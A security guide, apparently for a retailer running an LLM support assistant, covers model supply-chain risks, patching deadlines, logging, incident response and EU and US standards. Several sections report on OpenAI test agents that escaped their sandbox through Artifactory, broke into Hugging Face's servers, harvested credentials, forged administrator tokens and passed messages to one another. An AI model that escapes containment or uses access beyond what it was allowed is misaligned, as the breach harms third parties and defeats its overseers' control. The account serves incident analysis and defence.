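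The store that holds approved files can have flaws too. OpenAI ran JFrog's Artifactory, a store for software packages, inside its research network. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for one Artifactory update list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. According to OpenAI, in one attack an AI agent made Artifactory fetch a container image from an outside account and save it under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran the substituted image. If the retailer's registry had this flaw, the hash check at load would reject the substituted file.

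### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, which often contain API keys. The malicious versions encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

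Attackers got into LiteLLM's build system through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. The build system did not pin Trivy's version, so it picked up a compromised release. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names two more causes: every build step shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent publishing keys. The scanner could read the keys, which the attackers used to upload directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub never changed, so a deployer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign through several other projects before it reached LiteLLM.

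The accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available:

| Account | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI | 46 minutes | 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

The last row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and is probably the most reliable, since PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine. A deployer searching its own build logs should cover 08:00 to 16:00 UTC, which is wider than any of these windows and allows for all three accounts. LiteLLM puts the upload at 10:39 and tells users to check installations until 16:00, but its published search scripts start at 08:00.

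The download count overstates the number of victims, because automated build systems download the same package many times, but it does show how many installations accept the newest version. PyPI's figures work out at about 780 malicious downloads a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 LiteLLM installations in a normal minute. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations didn't fix a version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions, so a company could have installed one without choosing LiteLLM, for example through an agent framework.

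The attack was discovered quickly because the malware had a bug. According to Trend Micro, the bug made it start new processes endlessly until the machine failed. Without the bug, the malware might have gone on collecting keys for much longer.

LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it pinned its package versions. The retailer can get the same protection with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect ones. PyPI warns that the common `pip freeze` command records versions but not hashes. The gateway should also be allowed to connect only to the providers and internal services it needs, which would have stopped the malware from sending anything out.

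GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advises anyone who ran the malicious versions to assume that every credential available to LiteLLM was leaked. For a gateway, those credentials include the keys for every provider. LiteLLM resumed releases on 30 March from a new build system with separate environments, and has since begun signing its container images.

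### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's production systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own test agents. While taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, the agents escaped from their isolated environment through Artifactory and looked for the answers on Hugging Face.

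The agents got in by uploading datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. One dataset made a server return its own local files, including credentials. Another had an expression in its configuration written in Jinja2, the language of most chat templates, and the server ran the expression without restrictions.

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models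 and verified that its published packages were clean.

One agent changed a private source repository and started its automated build, although nothing reached a release. An attacker who wanted to reach Hugging Face's users could have tried to get a change into a release. The retailer doesn't have to rely on Hugging Face's assurance about Deskhand, because it can check Deskhand's files against the hashes it recorded at approval.

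Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The retailer needs only one token, on the machine that downloads models, so this should take minutes. The token should also be read-only. The agents had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and checked that they gave write access to the site before sharing them with one another.

After an intrusion that spread over a weekend, Hugging Face closed the two entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials more widely and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

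Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack logs to hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident, which is good advice for a company whose engineers can use one. The retailer could instead hire an outside investigator and confirm before any incident that the firm has a suitable model. Deskhand is too small to rely on for the investigation and might itself be a suspect.

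OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents probing the network, and the on-call staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. The retailer should decide in advance who can shut down a model on suspicion, and what evidence they need before turning it back on.

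### How quickly to patch

The Hugging Face attack used flaws that a skilled person could also have found. In the passage that Willison quotes, Hugging Face concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

Once a flaw is published, attackers don't have to find it themselves. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents noticed that a machine had a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel, fetched the public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an earlier case in which an attacker got in through a known type of target, a notebook program called Marimo that was open to the internet, and copied a database in under an hour. That account is second-hand, based on research by Sysdig.

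These cases show how fast an intrusion can move, which is a reason to count patching deadlines in hours rather than working days. If a fix comes out at 17:00 on Friday and the team first sees it at 9:00 on Monday, the flaw has been open for 64 hours, almost five times as long as OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face. The cases don't establish the typical delay between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack.

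Installing every new release immediately isn't safe either, as LiteLLM's users found. PyPI suggests a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days. This would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of telnyx, a second package attacked that week, whose malicious versions were available for under four hours. It wouldn't help against malware that takes a month to discover. It also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a tool that identifies security updates and lets them through.

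The retailer could use these deadlines, which are judgements based on a small number of cases:

| Situation | Install the fix within | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach the flaw, and an exploit is public or in use | 24 hours, including weekends | Block the affected function or shut the service down |
| Outsiders can reach the flaw, with no known exploit | 3 days | Block the affected function if possible |
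| Only internal machines can reach the flaw | 7 days | Check that the firewall really blocks everyone else |
| Routine release with no announced security fix | The next weekly update after a three-day wait | Keep the locked version |

Flaws that "outsiders can reach" should include those an attacker can trigger with text in a chat message or support ticket, even if the server has no internet connection.

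The last row matters because developers sometimes fix a flaw before announcing it. For example, the fix for the worst of the transformers flaws came out eleven weeks before the flaw's public record. A weekly update with a three-day wait would have installed the fix within about ten days of its release.

A 24-hour deadline leaves little time for testing, and a new inference engine can change a model's answers. The retailer can automate its fixed task set and security set so that they run overnight. Deskhand is easier to patch than the gateway, since the retailer can switch Deskhand off while the hosted model is working. The retailer needs at least two copies of the gateway so that it can update one at a time.

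### What to log

An investigator needs to reconstruct what happened without asking the model. One record per call is enough if it contains the following:

| Field | Who should write it | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time, request number and conversation number | Gateway | Which records belong together |
| Calling application and the user it acts for | Gateway | Whose access an attacker used |
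| Model version, or the hashes of the weights and chat template | Gateway, from the model server's report | Which answers came from a bad model |
| Policy version and decision | Gateway | Whether a rule allowed the call |
| Documents retrieved, with their versions | Application | Which ticket contained the attacker's text |
| Tool requests, results and refusals | The tool's own service | What the agent really did |
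| Tokens and cost | Gateway | Whether somebody is using a stolen credential |

No single component can fill in the whole record. The gateway can log the text of a retrieved ticket but may not have the ticket number, and the order service can log whether it returned an address. The application therefore has to pass the same request number to all of them.

Each caller also needs its own identity. Many of OpenAI's test workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so that credential couldn't show which agent had done what. Hugging Face's investigators were lucky enough to recover some of the agents' own logs from a machine the agents had used as a base. They matched these with Hugging Face's platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

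The retailer needs a separate record of every file its model servers load, with the file's hash, the machine and the time. Without this record, it would know which calls used Deskhand but might miss a test machine that loaded the file and never answered a customer.

All these records should go straight to a machine where the applications can add entries but can't change or delete them. They should contain the identifier of each access token, never the token itself.

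### Keeping prompts without keeping too much personal data

The difficulty with keeping full prompts is that they contain names, addresses and complaints, so a complete archive would be one of the most damaging things for the retailer to lose. Storing them is easy, since 6,000 calls a day with about 24 kilobytes of text in each would add up to around 53 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card.

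Keeping only the fields in the table avoids most of this. Those fields would be enough to find a stolen token or an unexpected refund, but they might not be enough to work out why the assistant gave 40 customers the wrong payment address, because the instruction could have been in a chat message that nobody kept.

Automatic redaction removes names and card numbers before storage, but it misses some and can delete evidence that an investigator needs, such as the stranger's order number and address in the poisoned-ticket attack. Replacing each value with an ordinary hash doesn't protect short values such as five-digit order numbers, because anyone can hash all 100,000 possibilities in a moment and find the match. A hash made with a secret key prevents this, provided that the key is stored separately from the logs.

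The retailer can also log a reference to each document instead of another copy. The log then records that the prompt included version 1 of ticket 5530, and the text stays in the ticket system under its existing permissions. This works only if the ticket system keeps old versions, since an attacker might edit the ticket after using it.

The best compromise is probably to keep the fields for a year, but the customers' messages and the model's answers for only 30 days. The retailer can encrypt each conversation with its own key and delete that key after 30 days, which also makes the copies in backups unreadable. The system should require two people to approve any access and should record each access. During an investigation, the security team can suspend deletion for the conversations involved.

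Keeping text for 30 days will sometimes not be enough. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another in Artifactory on 12 May, 68 days before the alert that led to the full investigation. With 30-day retention, more than half of the text from that period would have been deleted by the time of the alert. The fields would still have been available, so an investigator could have seen which caller wrote to the store and when. A company whose agents can do more damage than the retailer's may reasonably keep text for longer, if data-protection law allows it.

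### When a loaded model turns out to be malicious

Suppose that at 10:00 on 3 December 2026, the start-up announces that an intruder tampered with its build process in October. The altered release of Deskhand can run code when an inference engine loads it. The start-up signed the release without noticing the change, so the retailer's signature check passed. The announcement gives the release's hash, which matches an entry in the retailer's inventory. The hosted model is working normally.

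1. Stop further use. The security team withdraws Deskhand's approval, and the registry and gateway refuse it within five minutes. The assistant stays on the hosted model. If that fails, customers get the contact form and staff queue named in Deskhand's inventory record.
2. Find every copy. The team searches the load records for the hash, then searches disks, backups and engineers' laptops for files that never produced a record. It must also search for the hashes of any compressed or retrained versions made from the bad file.
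3. Isolate the machines. The team cuts their network connections but leaves them running, because malicious code and stolen keys may exist only in memory.
4. Revoke credentials. The team cancels everything those machines could read, including access to the registry and the logging system. It issues replacements only to clean machines, or the malware could steal the new ones as well.
5. Preserve evidence. The team copies each machine's memory and disk, records the hashes of the copies, keeps the malicious file offline and suspends the deletion of relevant prompts.
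6. Work out the harm. The gateway log shows which conversations Deskhand answered, and network logs show whether its server tried to connect to anything else.
7. Rebuild. The team wipes the machines, installs them from a trusted image and loads a model that has passed the full approval process.

Steps 3 and 4 should happen within minutes of each other, because isolation stops malware from stealing more but doesn't stop an attacker from using a key they already have.

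The second step is easy to get wrong. By 23 July, OpenAI had received reports that it had shut down everything using the family of models behind the attack. Six days later, it found and shut down another version that had been receiving little traffic. The retailer could similarly overlook a model that somebody tried once on a spare machine.

For the sixth step, suppose Deskhand has answered customers for four hours since its approval, during drills and outages. At the peak rate of 600 calls an hour, with three calls per conversation, that is at most 800 conversations. At a minute each, staff could read all of them in about 13 hours, if the text has been kept. They should look first for payment instructions, web addresses and unusual tool requests. The retailer also has to tell affected customers and any regulator within the legal deadlines.

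Restoring the machines without replacing their keys can let attackers back in. OpenAI's agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found the key material, along with code for forging tokens, in files left in Artifactory's cache. They made a new administrator token without breaking in again. The retailer should therefore replace signing keys as well as passwords, and empty caches instead of copying them to the rebuilt servers.

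LiteLLM's instructions to its users follow a different order: replace every secret, look for the malicious file, remove it immediately, and preserve evidence if a security team is investigating. Replacing secrets first makes sense because the malware had probably already sent them out. Deleting the file before copying it is riskier, because users may not yet know whether they will need an investigation. OpenAI followed the sequence above more closely on 5 July, when it took the compromised Artifactory system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

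LiteLLM's instructions also have no step for reviewing what a model told customers, since the malware didn't alter any models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) is written for security leaders whose companies run AI agents, but it covers an agent that attacked from outside. A malicious Deskhand would differ because the retailer installed it and gave it customers' messages. A deployer that adapts either document should add the search for derived model files and the review of past answers. It should then rehearse the adapted plan by having the security team declare the hash of a harmless test file malicious without warning.

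## What standards and laws require

Only the laws in this table bind the retailer automatically. The other documents matter when a contract requires one or when an insurer or regulator asks for one. For some of them, an outside assessor can check whether a company complies.

| Document | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Law | In force |
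| EU AI Act | Law | Partly in force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Certifiable standard | Published in December 2023 |
| ETSI's baseline for AI security | Standard that an assessor can check | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090, on threats to AI systems | Guidance | In draft in 2025; check for a final text |
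| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary list of controls | Published in July 2025 |
| OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard | Voluntary checklist | In draft in 2025; check for a final text |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary guidance | Preliminary draft |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Voluntary for companies | Concept paper and outline |
| NIST's SP 800-218A | Voluntary guidance | Final since July 2024 |

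The laws in the table are all European. The United States has no general federal law on how companies must secure the AI they deploy, and its executive orders mainly instruct government agencies. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

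### The EU's AI Act

The Act places most duties on "providers" and fewer on "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The retailer is probably both, because it wrote the application around the hosted model and runs it under its own brand. A shop that bought a finished assistant would usually be only a deployer.

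The Act's requirements depend on how a system is used. Answering questions about deliveries isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the main requirement for an assistant that does this is to make clear to customers that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. If the retailer's personnel department used Deskhand to sort job applications, that system would be high-risk, and the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to it from 2 December 2027. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI built into certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

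Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must make it resilient against people who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act doesn't specify how to do this, so a provider could scan every model file or none, but would have to defend the choice to a regulator. European standards bodies are writing more detailed standards. Once the European Commission has officially listed a standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply. Delays to these standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

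The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The retailer's plan to keep the basic fields of each call for a year would satisfy this. It is less clear whether the retailer could delete conversation text after 30 days, because the Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks but doesn't specify whether they must include the full text. A lawyer should review this before the retailer uses the plan for job applications.

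A deployer of a high-risk system must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to protect the model and the machines it runs on. This duty indirectly helps a retailer that uses such a model, but doesn't entitle the retailer to see evidence that the company has met it.

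Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Retraining Deskhand on old support tickets would use a tiny fraction of that, so the retailer would generally not become a provider. Under ETSI's standard, however, the same retraining makes the retailer a developer, with a developer's duties.

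### The Cyber Resilience Act

This law covers products with digital elements, which include software, and puts most of its duties on the manufacturer. It normally doesn't cover a website alone, but it probably covers a phone app that the retailer supplies to customers, even if the app is free. It probably also covers remote processing that the retailer designed and that the app can't work without. If the assistant is in the app, the gateway and Deskhand's server could therefore count as part of the product.

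From December 2027, the manufacturer must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, control access, protect data and programs from tampering, keep essential functions available, and provide security updates. It must also exercise due diligence on third-party components and keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies.

That minimum would have been of little help during the LiteLLM compromise. If the malicious version had arrived through an agent framework, a list of top-level dependencies would have included only the framework, so the retailer's lock file is better evidence of what was installed.

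### Reporting deadlines

| Law | What the company must report | First deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Tell affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround |
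| Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month after that |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health | 15 days for the provider, or less in the worst cases | Investigation and correction |

Reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the event. The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act already apply, including to products that were on sale before the law's main duties begin. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Another EU law, NIS2, sets similar 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for organisations in important sectors. It covers online marketplaces, but probably not a shop that sells only its own furniture.

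In the Deskhand incident described earlier, the start-up announced the tampering at 10:00 on Thursday 3 December. Suppose the retailer finds at 16:00 that day that somebody has copied customers' messages. The GDPR gives the retailer 72 hours to report this, until 16:00 on Sunday. If the assistant is also in the phone app and the incident counts as severe, the first report under the Cyber Resilience Act is due at 16:00 on Friday. The retailer won't have finished reading the affected conversations by then, but both laws let it report what it knows and add the rest later.

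In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach from 72 hours to 96. The retailer should plan for 72 unless its lawyers confirm that the deadline has changed. Its contract with the model provider should also set a deadline in hours for the provider to report breaches, because the GDPR only requires a company that processes data for another to report them "without undue delay".

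### Standards from ISO, ETSI and industry groups

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. An accredited auditor can certify this system. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation may leave one out if it records a good reason.

The auditor checks that the company has a process and follows it. A company could hold the certificate and still load Pickle files if it had assessed and accepted the risk. The certificate may also cover only one product or one office, so the retailer should ask a supplier for the scope statement.

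ETSI's standard is closer to an engineering specification, with requirements that an assessor can check. A retailer, for example, could submit its inventory, test results and recovery plan, and the assessor could decide whether each one meets the standard. However, an organisation that conforms to the standard is not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has 243 controls in 18 areas, including model security. It covers scanning model files and assigns controls to the parties in the supply chain, including the model provider, the application provider and the customer, which makes it useful for questioning suppliers. OWASP's standard suits testers, because its requirements begin with "Verify that" and have three levels of strictness.

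ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice on threats such as poisoning and model theft, but companies can't be certified against it. A supplier that claims to follow this or OWASP's standard should say which version it used.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security of every kind, lists 106 outcomes. The Cyber AI Profile goes through them and adds comments on AI. Megas and colleagues sort the comments into three focus areas:

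- Secure covers the protection of AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
- Defend covers the use of AI in an organisation's own defences.
- Thwart covers attacks in which the attacker uses AI.

Most of what the retailer needs is under Secure. Defend would apply if the retailer used an LLM to sort security alerts, and Thwart applies when it trains staff to recognise faked voices.

In each area, an outcome has a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Managing the identities of users and services gets a 1 under Secure and a 2 under Defend. Incident plans get only a 3 under Secure, although the draft gives fairly concrete advice there, which is to reduce the model's access, find the cause in the logs, and restore an earlier version of the model and perhaps its dataset. Megas and colleagues warn that "foundational" doesn't mean low priority, and call setting priorities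 "a subjective exercise".

NIST's April slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), list four options for the ratings: refine the three levels, add a fourth, rate how much AI changes each outcome, or drop the ratings. NIST prefers to drop them, partly because priorities could become dated as AI changes and partly because readers can't tell whether a rating under Defend refers to an opportunity or a risk. Since the current ratings may not last, the retailer shouldn't base its budget on them.

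Commenters also disliked the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply," which appears throughout the draft. Under Secure, it appears in seven of the ten outcomes on supply chains. One of these, on monitoring supplier risks, also has the highest priority, so readers learn that the task is urgent and that AI requires nothing new, which gives them little help. NIST now prefers to say that it identified no AI-specific considerations for a security programme.

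Public comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The roadmap includes at least one more public draft and another workshop before the final version.

### NIST's overlays and its guide to secure development

NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, predates LLM products. NIST plans a series of overlays, which adapt controls from the catalogue to particular kinds of system. An introductory volume will come first, followed by volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents, in that order. The retailer most needs the generative AI volume, so it has to wait for the third release.

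The January 2026 outline assumes that an organisation has already put in place NIST's "moderate" set of well over 200 controls, which is normal for a US agency but a lot for a furniture retailer. The outline shows how NIST would adapt 11 sample controls. It adds explanation to all of them and changes a setting in one, but doesn't change what any of them requires. The retailer can therefore start with the existing catalogue, since an assessor would probably check much the same text later.

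NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December, the project page still had only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline.

SP 800-218A adds practices for generative AI to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. NIST intends it for companies that produce models, companies that build systems with them, and buyers of those systems. The retailer is in the second group, and its suppliers may be in the first. NIST wrote the publication under a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked, but the guidance is final and still available.

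SP 800-218A relies on version 1.1 of the framework, from 2022, but NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*. A contract that mentions the framework should therefore name the version. NIST also plans to use SP 800-218A in the overlay for developers.

### Why NIST now writes "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The president's science adviser had until 28 November to draft a new definition for Congress.

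On 20 October, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so the "Cyber SI Profile" page links to a draft called the "Cyber AI Profile".

The change of name doesn't change any controls, but it can confuse buyers, because AI companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in nearly everything, while NIST's "predictive SI" includes a program that predicts when a pump will fail. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". The retailer should search for both terms and cite NIST documents by number.

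### How specific the controls are

NIST's wording ranges from very broad to fairly practical. These are exact extracts:

| Subject | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking products before use | "authenticity and integrity of hardware and software are assessed prior to acquisition and use" | Cybersecurity Framework, ID.RA-09 |
| Origin of data | "data provenance should be weighted just as heavily as software and hardware origin" | Draft Profile, GV.SC-01 |
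| Inventory | "Inventories should include AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data" | Draft Profile, ID.AM-02 |
| Identity | "unique and traceable identities and credentials" | Draft Profile, PR.AA-01 |
| Least privilege | "the minimum set of access rights for users, services, models, and pipelines" | Overlay outline, AC-06 |

The retailer could meet the first requirement by checking a signature, running a scanner or reading a supplier's brochure. The third is more useful, because an assessor can pick a key from the gateway and look for it in the inventory. The fourth would identify an organisation whose agents all share one credential, as many of OpenAI's agents did in its package store. None of the five specifies how often to check or how many errors to accept.

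Parts of the draft are more practical. Megas and colleagues suggest separating network traffic into four groups: people inside the company, ordinary automated programs, AI tools, and everything from outside. They also suggest monitoring traffic around model registries, which the retailer could do with an alert that fires whenever a model server tries to contact Hugging Face.

Vaguely worded rules still apply when attacks change. A more specific rule, such as one that required scanning for Pickle malware, would have missed poisoned chat templates. But the retailer's engineers need rules they can test, such as "servers reject any file whose hash isn't in the approval record", and they will have to write most of these themselves.

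### Which documents cover which functions

"Required" below means that an organisation must address the function to comply with the document. "Absent" means that the document has no provision specifically about the function, although a broader duty may apply.

| Function | AI Act, high-risk systems | Cyber Resilience Act | ETSI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Cloud Security Alliance |
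|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| Scanning of model files | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended in general terms | Recommended |
| Provenance | Required for data | Required as due diligence | Required | Required for data | Recommended | Recommended |
| Access | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Recommended | Recommended |
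| Agents | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Recommended | Recommended |
| Availability | Required | Required | Required as recovery plans | Required as monitoring | Recommended | Recommended |
| Incidents | Required | Required | Required | Required | Recommended | Recommended |

Most of the duties in the AI Act fall on the provider. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves access control largely to ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, to which many suppliers are also certified.

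Standards and laws cover scanning the least, even though a malicious model file can let an attacker take over a server. Skipping it is still risky, because after a break-in a regulator could ask how the retailer met its duty of due diligence on components, and replying that no law mentions scanners would not be enough.

The entries for agents reflect what the documents explicitly cover. ETSI requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which would apply to the assistant's access to orders and refunds. The two laws' general duties can apply to an agent, but the laws don't specify what permissions it should have. More detailed technical work is under way in MCP's authorisation rules and NIST's agent identity project.

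The six documents cover incident handling best. Availability requirements are also common, but none of the documents gives a numerical target such as 99.5%, so the retailer has to set its own.

### Overlap, delay and what defenders say

A company that sells to large customers might have to answer questions based on four or five of these documents. Much of the work is the same each time. The retailer can use one gateway log to show that it records events for the AI Act, logs user actions for ETSI and can trace an agent for NIST. The extra work comes from different vocabulary and forms, and from duties and definitions that differ slightly, such as the two definitions of a developer.

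Defenders reply that the newer documents build on older ones. Megas and colleagues say that the Profile isn't meant to replace existing frameworks, and they list related controls from other sources beside each outcome. Precise links would save work, but some are so loose that a company following every link would waste a lot of time. For example, the draft links OWASP's entry on supply-chain risk to the outcome about understanding the organisation's mission, and to several others that have little to do with suppliers.

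In the EU, if a product is both a high-risk AI system and covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that Act's essential security requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The company still has to meet the AI Act's other duties, such as those on logs and human oversight.

Delay is harder to excuse because the retailer already runs an agent, and NIST's overlay for agents is last in the queue. According to the summary by Megas and colleagues, participants at the January workshop on the draft Profile raised its stability over time and the need for worked examples. These goals conflict, because worked examples go out of date fastest.

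NIST's best defence is that most of the controls already exist. It said in its April slides that managing the risks of AI systems will take "largely" the same controls as any other software. This is true of much of the retailer's work, including short-lived credentials, pinned packages, narrow permissions and tested backups. It is less true of a backdoor in the weights or an instruction hidden in a support ticket, because the system can pass a conventional check and still fail.

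The retailer should start with the laws that apply to it, choose one list of controls for engineering, and add a column showing which requirements in other documents each control meets. It doesn't need to adopt everything. ETSI's standard is a reasonable choice for the list because it is finished, written for AI and clear about who does what. A US government supplier would do better to start from SP 800-53.

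### Whether compliance reduces incidents

None of these documents includes measurements of whether following it reduces break-ins. Megas and colleagues base the Profile's priorities on field observations and expert judgement, which is reasonable for a first draft but can't show how many incidents a company would avoid.

A proper test would need many companies. Suppose 10% of companies without a certificate have a serious AI security incident each year, and certification really halves this to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold,

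companies needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

A study would therefore need to follow about 860 companies for a year. It would also have to account for security team size, because companies that seek certificates probably have larger teams to begin with, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. Good logs could make it look less effective, because companies that keep them will notice and report more incidents.

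The retailer can run a simpler test on paper by asking, for each of ten known attacks, whether a company that followed a document to the letter would have stopped it. In November, for example, the Mir2k account replaced chat templates on Hugging Face with poisoned versions. A company could truthfully tell an assessor that it checks the integrity of its models whether it checks only that its files match the publisher's or compares each file with its own approved hash. Only the second check would have rejected the poisoned templates, because the publisher was the attacker.
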